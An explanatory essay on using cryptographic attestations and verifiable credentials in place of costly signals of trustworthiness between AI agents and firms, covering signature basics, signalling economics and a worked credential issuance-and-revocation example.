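# Replacing costly signals of trustworthiness with cryptographic attestations and verifiable credentials

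## What it takes to check a claim: signatures, issuers and verifiers

A cryptographic attestation is a statement signed by a person, an organisation or a device, in a form that a computer can check. Some computer chips, for example, sign attestations about the software loaded on them. A verifiable credential is a signed, machine-readable set of claims about a subject, such as a university degree, which anyone with the issuer's public key can check. Attestations and credentials could partly replace costly signals, such as years of study or a long record of honest dealing, which persuade because faking them would take an untrustworthy person more time, money or effort than it is worth.

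Claims are hardest to check between strangers. CCTI, a British research centre that opened in November 2026, gives the example of a manufacturer's AI agent looking for a new supplier. The supplier's agent makes claims about its production process, carbon footprint and finances. The two firms have never dealt with each other and the records behind the claims are confidential, so the buyer's agent cannot check any of them. Human auditors do this checking today, but they are too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale. *Emission Impossible* (Man, Kleppmann and Madhavapeddy, 2025) describes the same problem in carbon reporting, where companies rely on unverified data because paying a third party to verify every report along a supply chain would be uneconomical.

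A claim is cheap talk if it takes no money or effort to make, nobody can check it, and it carries no penalty if false. Much of what agents now tell each other is cheap talk. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google that lets agents find and call one another, each agent publishes an "Agent Card" listing its skills. These cards are self-claims, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), and nobody vouches for their accuracy. The format also has no field for how often the agent gets the answer right (Mittal 2026, *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*), so a reliable agent and an unreliable one can publish the same card.

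### Four ways to be believed

The supplier could point to its reputation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as the private threshold that a delegator sets for the case at hand. The same history might therefore be enough for a trial order but far too little for a five-year contract. A new firm has no history, however good it is. Reputation also works slowly where harm is hard to trace, as when private data leaks and nobody can tell which agent leaked it.

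It could send a costly signal instead, such as a long warranty, which is expensive for a firm whose parts keep failing.

The buyer could instead inspect the supplier by visiting the factory, testing a sample, or giving the supplier's agent a task whose answer the buyer already knows, which Mittal calls a challenge or canary. Inspection gives the buyer first-hand evidence, but the supplier has to grant access and every new buyer has to repeat the work. A good result today is also weak evidence of how the agent will perform next month if the supplier can replace the underlying model without telling the buyer.

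The remaining way to check a claim is to rely on a statement signed by someone the buyer already trusts. One party inspects carefully and many buyers use the result. But this may only move the problem to the signer, who could be careless or bribed. Mittal proposes that signers publish a transcript that lets others re-run the test, so that the signer acts more like a notary than a judge. That helps with a public benchmark, but Mittal concedes that some abilities are not cheap to re-test, and for those the buyer must still take the signer's word.

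Hu and Rong use a different scheme, cited in *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), with six categories: brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. A bare claim is cheap talk. A stake is a deposit the sender loses if caught lying, which makes it a kind of costly signal. Constraint differs from the other five because limiting what an agent can do reduces the need to believe it.

Signed statements matter more when the parties know less about each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares three settings. Inside one organisation, the operator knows where each agent came from. Inside a federation, a shared agreement binds the members. An open network has neither of these safeguards, so without trustworthy infrastructure to issue and verify claims, an agent can only infer trustworthiness from behaviour, which a cheat can easily fake.

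### The tools behind a signature

A **hash** is a short string that serves as a fingerprint of a file. A hash function accepts an input of any length and returns a string of fixed length, which changes if the input changes at all. SHA-256, a common one, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. Its designers intended it to be infeasible to work out the input from the string, or to find two inputs with the same string. If the buyer holds the hash of a 300-page test report, it can check whether the copy it later receives is the same report.

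A **key pair** is two mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. A **digital signature** is a number that only the private key can produce and that anyone can check with the public key. A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, shows how this is possible:

- The supplier's public key is the pair (33, 3). Its private key is 7.
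- The supplier hashes a document and gets 4. It computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. That is the signature.
- The buyer computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. It hashes the document itself, also gets 4, and accepts the signature.

The buyer did not need to know the private key, 7, to check the signature. If someone had altered the document on the way, the check would fail unless the altered version happened to have the same hash. That is quite possible with hashes this small but is not a practical worry with real ones. A forger could work out the 7 here by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys typically replace 33 with a number of at least 617 digits, and the scheme's safety depends on how hard that number is to factor.

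According to the *digital signature* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, a signature provides evidence of origin, evidence that nobody has altered the data, and "non-repudiation", meaning that the signer cannot credibly deny having signed. A signature does not provide secrecy, so anyone who intercepts a signed document can read it unless the sender has also encrypted it.

This shows only that whoever holds a certain private key signed the document. The buyer still needs to know whose key it is. Barker, in *Recommendation for Obtaining Assurances for Digital Signature Applications*, lists what a valid signature depends on besides the arithmetic, including assurance that the claimed owner possesses the private key and of who that owner is. On the web, a certificate authority links the key to a name. IEEE's *Digital signatures* explains that the authority issues a signed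 certificate that binds a public key to an identity.

But checking the authority's signature also takes a public key, and somebody has to vouch for that key too. This leads to a **certificate chain**. Suppose a regional authority signed the supplier's certificate, and a national authority, whose public key is already stored on the buyer's machine, signed the regional authority's certificate. The buyer checks the signature on the document and then the signatures on the two certificates. The chain ends at the national authority's key, the root of trust, which the buyer accepts without further proof because somebody decided to install it.

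That decision can be broad or narrow. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet reference document on checking remote machines, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues call stored keys of this kind "trust anchors" and attach data to each that limits what its owner may vouch for. They add that a verifier can store one device's key instead of its manufacturer's key, and so trust only that device rather than every device the manufacturer has endorsed.

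A **commitment** lets someone fix a value now and reveal it later. Suppose the supplier and the buyer each want to name a price without seeing the other's first. The supplier chooses £940, attaches a long random number, hashes the two together and sends the hash. The buyer then names its own price. Finally, the supplier reveals the £940 and the random number, and the buyer recomputes the hash to confirm that the supplier did not change its price after hearing the buyer's. Without the random number, the buyer could hash every plausible price and see which one matched. *Scaling Trust* (2026), from the UK research agency ARIA, which funds CCTI, uses "credible commitment" to mean an agent verifiably binding itself to a future course of action. A hash commitment binds the sender only to a value, not to any future action.

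A **nonce** is a fresh, unpredictable random number that stops old answers from being replayed. If a machine signs "my software is up to date" in January and an attacker takes control of it in March, the attacker can resend the January statement, because its signature is still mathematically valid. To prevent this, the verifier first sends a nonce, which the machine must include in what it signs. The January statement cannot contain a nonce the verifier generated in March. Birkholz and colleagues caution that the nonce shows the signature is recent, but the facts in the statement may be older. For example, a machine might record its state when it starts up and sign the record days later.

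A recipient can also replay a statement by passing it on to another recipient as if it were meant for the second recipient. The *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026) lets the issuer name the intended verifier in the signed statement, and any other verifier must then reject it.

### Attestation, credential and certification

People use these three words almost interchangeably, and the differences show up when one asks who signs, what they claim and how they know.

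| | Who signs | What the signer claims | How the signer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Any person, organisation or device | That something is so, such as "this program was loaded" | It varies: a chip may have measured the program, while a manager may be repeating what a colleague said |
| Verifiable credential | The issuer | One or more facts about a subject, such as "this firm holds an export licence" | From the issuer's records or checks; the format itself guarantees neither |
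| Certification | An independent third party | That the subject meets a named standard | By examining the subject, for instance through tests or an audit |

A single audit can involve certification, an attestation and a verifiable credential. An auditor certifies a supplier by examining it against ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security, and finding that it passes. The statement the auditor then signs is an attestation. It is also a verifiable credential if the auditor puts it into a format that the supplier's agent can show to other agents. The credential makes the audit's result portable but adds no knowledge about the supplier.

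ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that certifiers work from, uses "attestation" more narrowly, for a statement that a subject fulfils specified requirements, issued after a review and a decision. It calls the statement a declaration if the subject makes it about itself and certification if an independent body makes it. An internal audit is still a first-party activity when the firm hires an outsider to do it under the firm's control. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses "attestation" more broadly, both for technical assurances about a system and for the paperwork with which companies document approved uses of AI models. "Certificate" also has two meanings, since cryptographers use it for a record that ties a key to a name and factory managers use it for a document showing that the plant passed.

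### Three questions about "hard to fake"

Calling a credential hard to fake can mean at least three things: that the signature is real, that the statement is true, or that the statement is relevant to trustworthiness.

If a credential states that the supplier emits two kilograms of carbon dioxide per component, the tools above can show that the issuer signed it, provided nobody has stolen the issuer's key. They can't show that the figure is correct, and the issuer may have copied it from a spreadsheet that the supplier sent. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains the main standard for these credentials, *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0*. The 2024 draft states that being able to verify a credential "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". The standard became final in May 2025. ISO/IEC, by contrast, defines "verification" as confirming truthfulness through objective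 evidence. A software engineer and an auditor can therefore both report that they have verified the same credential, even though only the auditor has checked the emissions.

Even if the figure is true, the supplier may still deliver late, or take the deposit and vanish. Issuers of web certificates have put this limit in writing. For an Extended Validation certificate, a certificate authority checks which legal entity controls a website, down to its registration number. CA/Browser Forum's *EV Guidelines 2.0.4*, the industry's rules for these certificates, disclaim any assurance that the entity is "trustworthy, honest, or reputable in its business dealings", that it obeys the law, or even that it is actively doing business. A fraudster with a properly registered company could therefore pass every identity check and qualify for the certificate.

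A signature alone cannot settle whether to trust the other party, because that depends on what the verifier is deciding. Birkholz and colleagues treat trustworthiness as a quality of the other system, and trust as a choice someone makes about it. Evidence that a sender's software is unmodified may matter a great deal to a bank deciding whether to accept a payment instruction, but it is of little use to a buyer who wants to know whether a supplier can afford to finish an order.

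### What "cheap" covers

Signed evidence costs money to obtain, show and check, and these costs can change independently. Suppose a full evaluation of a supplier costs £10,000 and checking a signature costs a penny. If forty buyers each run their own evaluation, they spend £400,000 in total. If one trusted party evaluates the supplier and the forty buyers check its signature, the total is £10,000.40. The evaluation still costs £10,000, so the saving comes from doing it only once and disappears if each buyer insists on a different evaluator.

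Showing evidence takes almost no computing time, but it can reveal a supplier's secrets. An honest firm may choose to stay unverified rather than give its customer list to a stranger. Man and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs for this reason. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it, so a supplier could support its emissions figure without disclosing the records.

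The effort of checking a claim depends partly on who does the work. Birkholz and colleagues describe two models. In the "passport" model, the subject has its evidence examined once and shows the signed result to anyone who asks. In the "background check" model, the subject gives raw evidence to the party it is dealing with, which forwards it to a specialist for appraisal. The passport model saves effort when the subject deals with many parties, but the result can be out of date by the time it is shown. In both models, someone must first decide which signers to accept, and for AI agents most of that work has yet to be done. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the cryptographic standards exist, but agents have no equivalent of Let's Encrypt, the free certificate authority that helped make encrypted connections normal on the web.

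Lowering the cost of obtaining evidence for everyone can make that evidence worthless. Mittal notes that a genuine attestation separates good agents from bad ones only because earning it costs more for an agent that lacks the ability. If a bad supplier can get the same credential for the same small fee, the buyer learns only that the supplier paid the fee.

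## Why honest signals are usually expensive, and when they need not be

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out when a signal separates good senders from bad ones, and how much the good ones have to spend on it. In the paper, employers cannot observe an applicant's ability before hiring, so applicants signal it through education. The same arithmetic applies to a supplier trying to show that it is honest.

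### The price of being believed

In this example, an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able worker is worth 1. The employer will pay 2 to anyone it believes to be able and 1 to anyone else, so being believed able is worth 1 to a worker. Before applying, a worker can acquire any amount of education, s, which costs an able worker s/2 and a less able worker s, counting time and effort as well as money. Education affects only what the employer believes.

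Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone who has at least a certain amount of education. Each worker compares the gain of 1 with the cost of meeting the requirement:

| Education required | Less able worker's net gain | Able worker's net gain | Who acquires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Everyone, so the employer learns nothing |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | Only able workers |
| 1.8 | −0.8 | 0.1 | Only able workers |
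| 2.4 | −1.4 | −0.2 | Nobody |

Any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the groups. If "able" means honest and "less able" means dishonest, each honest person has to waste more than 0.5, over half the value of being believed, while the dishonest spend nothing.

Raising the requirement from 1.2 to 1.8 makes able workers waste more without improving the sorting. But an employer who demands 1.8 has no reason to lower it, because they find that everyone who meets it is able and everyone who doesn't is not. Spence shows that employers could even demand 1.1 from men and 1.9 from women of the same ability. Able women would then spend 0.95 to prove their ability, while able men would spend 0.55.

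Able workers can lose from signaling. If half of all workers are able and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With a requirement of 1.2, able workers earn 2 and spend 0.6 on the signal, which leaves them 1.4, and the others earn 1. Both groups would have been better off with no signal. Able workers gain from signaling only if they are rare enough. If a fifth of workers are able, for example, the average is 1.2, which is less than the 1.4 they keep by signaling.

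Reducing the signal's cost by the same proportion for everyone does not reduce the waste. If the cost halves, to s/4 for able workers and s/2 for the rest, a requirement of 1.2 no longer keeps out the less able, who now pay 0.6 to gain 1. The employer has to require between 2 and 4 instead, and able workers again spend more than 0.5. The minimum waste depends on the ratio between the two groups' costs. If a unit of the signal costs honest senders half of what it costs cheats, the honest senders waste at least half the value of being believed. If it costs them a hundredth as much, they need to waste only a little over a hundredth of that value.

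If the signal becomes free for everyone, no requirement can separate honest people from cheats, because a cheat can meet any of them. The same is true whenever the signal costs both groups the same. Spence adds that people may still acquire such a signal. If employers assume the worst about anyone without it, everyone acquires it, and it remains a job requirement even though it carries no information.

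### What AI did to the cover letter

Job applications show what happens when a signal suddenly takes almost no effort to produce. On Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short online jobs, workers apply with a price and a written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs, from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They used a language model to score how well each proposal was tailored to the job posting, and gave no credit for tailoring if the worker had sent nearly the same text elsewhere. They also used the site's click records to estimate how long each worker spent on an application, which before ChatGPT averaged about a minute and a half.

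Before ChatGPT, a tailored proposal carried information about the worker. Workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored proposals, and those who made more effort were more likely to do the job well once hired. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored than another improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, for jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. In applications from after March 2024, the same difference was worth only about $15. Employers were still willing to pay more for tailoring, even though it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the ones that took less time scored higher for tailoring.

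To estimate who loses without the signal, Galdin and Silbert fitted a version of Spence's model to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market without written proposals. Employers in the simulation hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Ratings and other visible characteristics could not replace the proposals, because they explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Able workers also tended to have higher costs, so they did badly when workers competed mainly on price. The total gains to workers and employers fell by only 1%, partly because workers no longer spent time on proposals and partly because the weaker workers were cheaper. The simulation removed the signal completely, which had not happened in the real market.

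Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, measured how employers on Freelancer.com responded when workers could generate cover letters with AI. In April 2023 the site gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a button that wrote a cover letter for them. Employers could not see who had used it. Across 5.8 million applications in web programming and internet marketing, using the tool made letters more tailored by 1.3 standard deviations, and the workers who had previously written the least tailored letters gained the most. The correlation between tailoring and getting a callback then fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so workers who still wrote their own letters gained less from tailoring them. The drop was larger among employers who had hired recently and perhaps knew the applicant pool better.

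Employers turned to work histories instead. The correlation between callbacks and the site's reputation score, which summarises a worker's past jobs and reviews, rose by 22%. This is sensible, but it favours established workers over newcomers.

Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs. This need not conflict with the simulation, which mostly changes which workers get hired and has only small effects on the totals. The data also end five months after the tool's launch. A more serious limitation is that both studies cover one website, and AI may not have the same effect everywhere. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026) cites a study of applicants for jobs and startup funding in which AI use made screening more accurate in some circumstances and less accurate in others. According to *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026),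 the direction depends on how AI changes the signals of applicants with different expertise. Spence's model would predict this, because a tool that helps experts more than novices widens the gap between them and makes the signal more informative.

One remedy is to ban AI from the test so that the signal takes effort to produce again, though this also brings back the wasted effort. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) suggests that a ban may restore a signal's value. It also reports that when Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned AI-generated content, answers became longer and showed more expertise, but fewer people took part.

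### Honesty needs cheating to be costly

The other remedy is to keep the signal easy for honest senders and make it burdensome only for cheats. Many biologists used to think this was impossible. Amotz Zahavi's 1975 handicap principle holds that a peacock's tail is an honest sign of health because it is wasteful, and only a healthy bird can bear the waste.

*Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) shows that honest signals need not be wasteful, even when sender and receiver want different things. In its simplest example, an animal can advertise any level of quality without penalty unless it exaggerates, in which case it dies. Every animal therefore advertises exactly its true quality, and others believe it. The penalty keeps the signals honest, but no animal incurs it because none exaggerates. Real penalties are less drastic, but the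 paper proves that smoother ones also work if they rise steeply once a sender starts to exaggerate.

A male sparrow's black bib indicates how well he fights, and growing a bigger one takes almost no resources. But a rival can test the signal by starting a fight, and other sparrows attack birds whose bibs are too large for their fighting ability. A peahen can't test a male's genetic quality this way, because it shows only later, in his offspring. Lachmann and colleagues therefore predict that signals will be costly unless the two sides' interests coincide or the receiver can verify the claim.

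They also point out that when a signal is honest because it is hard to produce, senders benefit from finding easier ways to produce it, and over time these innovations can destroy the signal. Language models were such an innovation for cover letters. If the cost comes from punishment by receivers, senders cannot reduce it by innovating, and receivers have little reason to reduce it.

Later work made the result more general. *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap* (Bergstrom and Lachmann) found that, in a standard model of begging between relatives, free honest signals leave everyone better off than the costly ones biologists had studied before. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) proved for a broad class of models that the cost to honest senders does not affect whether honesty is stable. Their signals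 can be costly, free or even beneficial to send. Honesty is stable when a sender who departs from it ends up worse off. The proof shows that an honest arrangement can last, but not that a population will ever arrive at one, a limit the paper acknowledges.

Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) conclude in *A general signalling theory* that biologists should abandon the handicap principle. This does not contradict Spence. Honest senders in his example waste at least half the value of being believed because he assumes that the signal costs them half of what it costs cheats.

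### When a cheap credential works

Cryptographic credentials could greatly widen that gap. Suppose a contract is worth £100,000 to a supplier, and use that value as the unit for all amounts, so V = 1. An honest supplier can get a credential for a fee k. A dishonest supplier has to get one by forgery, bribery or theft, and the cheapest method costs f. The buyer or an auditor later catches a cheat with probability p and imposes a penalty L, which might be a fine, a lost deposit or lost future business.

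- The honest supplier gains V and pays k, so it gets the credential if k < V.
- The dishonest supplier also gains V, but pays f and expects to lose p × L on average. It stays away if f + pL > V.

The credential separates the two if both conditions hold. With k = 0.01, f = 0.2, p = 0.5 and L = 2, the honest supplier pays £1,000 and gains a net £99,000 from the £100,000 contract. The cheat pays £20,000 for the forgery and has an even chance of losing £200,000. That is an expected cost of £120,000, so cheating loses £20,000 on average. In Spence's example, the honest supplier would have had to waste over £50,000 to achieve the same separation.

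The fee k does not appear in the cheat's condition. An issuer can therefore make the credential almost free for honest suppliers without weakening it, provided that this does not also make it easier to forge or to obtain dishonestly. The other numbers leave less room for error:

| What changes | Cheat's expected cost, f + pL | Value of being believed, V | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 | 1 | The cheat loses 0.2 |
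| Forging becomes free | 1.0 | 1 | The cheat breaks even |
| Auditors catch only a quarter of cheats | 0.7 | 1 | The cheat gains 0.3 |
| The cheat can close the firm and lose only 0.5 | 0.45 | 1 | The cheat gains 0.55 |
| The contract is worth £150,000 | 1.2 | 1.5 | The cheat gains 0.3 |

The last row means that the same credential can be good enough for a small order but not for a large one.

This calculation assumes that a cheat who is caught has already received the £100,000. If the buyer checks before paying, the cheat can expect only (1 − p)V, or £50,000 here, and the condition becomes much easier to meet, so early checks are more useful than late ones.

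If the scheme works, nobody cheats and nobody pays the penalty. But somebody still has to pay for the checks, because without them p falls to zero. If auditors examine half of all suppliers, at £10,000 per audit, and never miss a cheat, then p is 0.5 and the checks cost an average of £5,000 per supplier. The fee brings the total to £6,000, still far below £50,000.

Harsher penalties can make up for weak checks, but they hurt honest suppliers whom auditors accuse by mistake. With a 1% chance of a false accusation and L = 2, an honest supplier expects to lose 0.02, twice the fee. If auditors caught only 1% of cheats, L would have to exceed 80 to deter them. At the same rate of false accusations, an honest supplier's expected loss would then exceed 0.8, more than the waste in Spence's example. Lachmann and colleagues make a similar point about sparrows. If birds often misread each other's bibs,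 they will have harmful fights even when every bib is honest. Signatures can prevent mistakes about who said what, but they can't prevent an auditor's mistakes about a factory.

### A laboratory test

Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested whether honesty depends on what honest senders pay or on what cheats would pay. They had 196 students in Budapest play a game for money. Each sender had either high or low quality, hidden from the receiver, and wanted the receiver to hand over a resource worth 1,200 forints. The receiver earned the same amount for giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing it to a low-quality one, and could judge quality only by which of two signals the sender chose.

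In the version that should produce honesty, the stronger signal cost high-quality senders 200 forints more than the weaker one and low-quality senders 1,500 more, which exceeded the value of the resource. Senders chose the signal that matched their quality 71% of the time. That fell to 49%, no better than chance, when both signals cost the same, and to 56% when the stronger signal cost everyone an extra 1,500. The experiment also varied whether high-quality senders paid 100 forints for the stronger signal, got it free or received 100 for sending it, but this made no significant difference.

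The experiment supports the theory, but it did not test a signal that costs honest senders nothing, because even when high-quality senders got the stronger signal free, they gave up 200 forints that the weaker one would have paid them. The right incentives also did not quickly produce a well-functioning market. Receivers made the right decision only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the final rounds, over 90% of low-quality senders used the weaker signal, but only about 65% of high-quality senders used the stronger one. The scheme therefore deterred cheats better than it persuaded honest senders to use the stronger signal. Credential issuers could have similar trouble persuading honest people to take part in the early years, when few buyers ask for credentials.

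### When silence counts as bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that honest senders will take part without persuasion, an argument known as unravelling. If proof is free and impossible to fake, buyers will treat silence as bad news, so almost everyone will end up disclosing.

Suppose five suppliers have qualities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a buyer pays each one according to the quality it expects. If nobody proves anything, the buyer pays everyone the average, 3. Suppliers 4 and 5 can earn more by proving their quality, so they do. The buyer then knows that a silent supplier is 1, 2 or 3 and pays 2. Supplier 3 now gains by proving its quality, which lowers the average of the silent suppliers to 1.5, so supplier 2 proves its quality too. Only supplier 1 stays silent, so the buyer can infer every supplier's quality even though none was forced to disclose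 it.

Unravelling stops early if proof costs something. At a cost of 0.6, supplier 2 would pay 0.6 to raise its price from 1.5 to 2, so it stays silent and the buyer cannot distinguish it from supplier 1. At a cost of 1.2, supplier 3 stays silent too. Cheaper credentials therefore save money and also make silence more suspicious. Suppliers may also stay silent to protect secrets that a proof would reveal, so zero-knowledge proofs would make silence more suspicious too.

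It also stops if the buyer cannot tell whether a silent supplier has any proof to show. Suppose half of the suppliers at each level of quality have never had access to an auditor. Suppliers 1 and 2 can then hide their poor results and pass as suppliers that were never audited. The buyer pays silent suppliers about 2.57, the average quality of everyone who shows no proof. This is more than the bad suppliers deserve and much less than an excellent supplier without an auditor deserves, and the excellent supplier can do nothing about it. While a credential is new and many honest firms still lack it, a buyer will therefore turn away good suppliers if it assumes the worst about silence and overpay bad ones if it does not.

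Some buyers can judge quality for themselves, which gives good suppliers another reason not to signal. In *Signaling to Experts*, Kurlat and Scheuer (2017) extended Spence's model to include employers with direct but imperfect information about workers, and found that some able workers then don't signal.

### Signals that work by losing something

Some costly signals are meant to prove a fact, such as a supplier's quality, but others seem to work because the sender accepts a loss. For example, a supplier might build a production line that is useless for any other customer, or an AI developer might delay a profitable product. A critic of cheap credentials could argue that no certificate of fact can replace these signals, because they show what the sender is willing to give up.

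An honest supplier plans to serve the buyer for ten years, which is worth 3 to it. A dishonest one plans to take a single advance payment, worth 1, and disappear. If the production line costs each of them 2, only the honest supplier will build it, because it gains more from being believed. Számadó and colleagues count such differences in benefit among the things that can keep signals honest. A credential could confirm to a buyer on another continent that the supplier had built the line, but the supplier would still have to spend the money, because an auditor cannot inspect a plan to stay for ten years.

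The objection is therefore right about this case, but the loss is weaker evidence of good intentions than it appears. A cheat who expected to steal 5 would also spend 2 on a production line. The loss shows only that the supplier expects to gain more than it spent, so the buyer has to work out how it expects to make that gain.

A deposit that the supplier loses only if someone proves a breach of the agreement can often serve the same purpose with much less waste. If a cheat on the £100,000 contract above has no other costs and someone proves the breach half the time, a deposit of just over £200,000 deters cheating. An honest supplier gets all of it back and loses only the interest, about £10,000 if the rate is 5% over the period. Signed records make deposits more practical because they help prove what the supplier promised and what it delivered.

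Deposits work badly when breaches are hard to prove. If only one breach in twenty is proved, the deposit has to exceed £2 million, and the interest on it uses up the whole £100,000 that the honest supplier hoped to gain. A deposit is worthwhile only if the probability of proving a breach is higher than the interest rate over the period, and it wastes less than the signal in Spence's example only if the probability is more than twice that rate. If nobody could prove a breach before the supplier got its deposit back, no deposit would be large enough. The buyer would then have to rely on losses the supplier has already taken, or limit what the supplier can do.

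## How a verifiable credential is issued, shown, checked and withdrawn

Suppose Firm X, a manufacturer, wants its AI purchasing agent to buy parts from a supplier that has never heard of the firm. The supplier will start work only if it knows the agent has authority to pay, so Firm X asks its bank for a verifiable credential with the claim "this agent may spend up to £5,000 for Firm X until 31 March". The bank is the issuer, the agent is the holder and the supplier is the verifier.

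### Issuing and storing the credential

Before signing, the bank checks that the request came from someone entitled to commit the firm's money and that the agent belongs to Firm X. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity system for AI agents in which the issuer gets a signed statement from whoever controls the agent. The agent also signs its request, which shows the bank that it holds the private key matching its public key.

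The bank then writes the claims in the format of the W3C data model:

| Part of the credential | Contents in this example |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The bank's identifier |
| Validity | 1 January to 31 March |
| Subject | The agent's identifier |
| Claims | Acts for Firm X; may spend up to £5,000 |
| Status | The address of a revocation list, and entry number 40,210 |
| Proof | The bank's signature and a pointer to its public key |

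The standard defines general fields such as the issuer and the dates, but it has no field for a spending limit. W3C requires anyone who adds a term to publish its definition. The bank's definition has to specify whether the £5,000 includes tax, and whether it applies to each order or to all orders together. If the supplier reads the term differently, the two sides can disagree about what the agent may do even though the signature is valid.

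*Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.0* (Bernstein, Burnett et al., 2026) describes how a credential is signed. Software first puts the credential into a standard form that ignores details such as spacing and field order, so that copies with the same meaning have the same hash. It then hashes the result and signs the hash. In W3C's basic schemes, the signature also covers a second hash, of the proof's details, so changing the signing date or the pointer to the bank's key would invalidate the signature.

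The agent keeps the credential in a wallet, a program for storing credentials. The agent's private key needs more protection than the credential, because a thief who copies only the credential cannot prove that it belongs to them. Xu and colleagues give each agent an everyday key for signing and reserve a separate administrative key for changing the agent's public record. If someone steals the everyday key, Firm X can replace it using the administrative key.

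### Showing and checking it

When the agent places an £800 order, the supplier sends it a nonce. The agent puts the credential and the nonce into a package, signs the package with its own key and sends it back. W3C calls this package a verifiable presentation. The supplier's software then makes seven checks:

1. The agent's signature is valid and covers the nonce, so nobody is replaying an old presentation.
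2. The bank's signature is valid, so nobody has altered the claims.
3. The credential's subject is the agent that signed the package, so the agent is not using someone else's credential.
4. Today's date falls within the validity period.
5. The bank has not revoked the credential.
6. The supplier accepts this bank as an issuer of this kind of claim.
7. The order fits the claims: £800 is less than £5,000, and the invoice is addressed to Firm X.

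In the procedure that Xu and colleagues describe, a verifier checks the nonce, both signatures, the subject, the dates and the issuer, but not whether the credential has been revoked. A supplier that followed this procedure would accept a credential even if the bank had withdrawn it.

The seven checks together do not enforce a total limit of £5,000. The agent could show the same credential to ten suppliers and order £5,000 of parts from each, because a signed file does not keep a running total. To prevent this, the bank would have to approve each payment against the remaining budget. Credentials are better suited to facts that don't change with each use, such as holding a degree or an export licence.

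### Withdrawing it

Suppose on 10 February Firm X finds that the agent has been ordering the wrong parts. The bank cannot delete every copy of the credential, so to withdraw it, the bank has to publish a notice where suppliers will look.

W3C's status list groups many credentials together to keep suppliers' lookups private. With the simplest method, a separate web page for each credential, the bank would see each time a supplier looked up the agent and could work out whom Firm X was dealing with. By default, the list is a string of 131,072 bits, one per credential, with 0 for a credential in force and 1 for a revoked one. To revoke the agent's credential, the bank changes bit 40,210 from 0 to 1. Each supplier downloads the whole list and looks up that bit itself, so the bank learns only that the supplier was interested in one of the credentials on the list. The full list takes up 16 kilobytes,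 but according to Bernstein and colleagues, it compresses to a few hundred bytes when the issuer has revoked only a handful of credentials.

The list gives little privacy if the bank has issued only a dozen credentials. The supplier also knows the entry number, so it can keep checking the list after the sale and find out if Firm X withdraws the agent's authority.

A supplier that downloads the list once a day may accept a revoked credential for up to a day. It could download the list for every order, but then it could not sell anything while the bank's server was down. In *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, Saavedra Martinez (2026) proposes rejecting any credential whose status the verifier cannot confirm, and accepts that an outage could therefore block honest agents. The bank could instead issue credentials that last only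 an hour, renew them automatically, and stop renewing them when it wants to withdraw the agent's authority. This removes the need for a revocation list, but the bank's server has to keep issuing new credentials all day.

### Which issuers count

A fraudster can generate a key pair, call himself the Bank of Northern Trade and sign a credential for £5,000. His signature will be valid, the dates will be current and no revocation list will include the credential. Only the sixth check, in which the supplier decides whether to trust the issuer, can stop him. Cryptography cannot settle that question, and W3C leaves the choice of issuers outside the scope of its standard.

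The supplier could keep its own list of banks it knows, or use a trust list that someone else maintains. W3C's examples are lists that follow a European standard for trust services, and Adobe's list of approved providers. *Verifiable Credentials for Recognition v0.9* (Jeyakumar, Chadwick and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing trust lists as verifiable credentials, so that software can check who signed a list and whether it is still valid. An entry can also limit what an issuer may issue. In the document's example, an education body recognises a university as an issuer of bachelor's degrees and a community college as an issuer of associate degrees. A similar list could recognise a bank for spending limits but not for safety certificates.

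However, anyone can publish such a list, including the fraudster, who would put his own bank on it. Jeyakumar and colleagues therefore tell verifiers to accept a list only if they have an independent reason to trust its publisher, not just because others have accepted it. The supplier might accept a list from the national banking regulator, for example, because the regulator inspects banks and can close them. The format is experimental and not yet fit for real use.

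Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) do not solve this problem either. A DID is an address that leads to a document containing its owner's public keys. The owner can create one without asking a central registry, and can later change keys while keeping the same address. A DID helps the supplier find the bank's current key, but the fraudster can create one as easily as the bank can. W3C's credentials work without DIDs.

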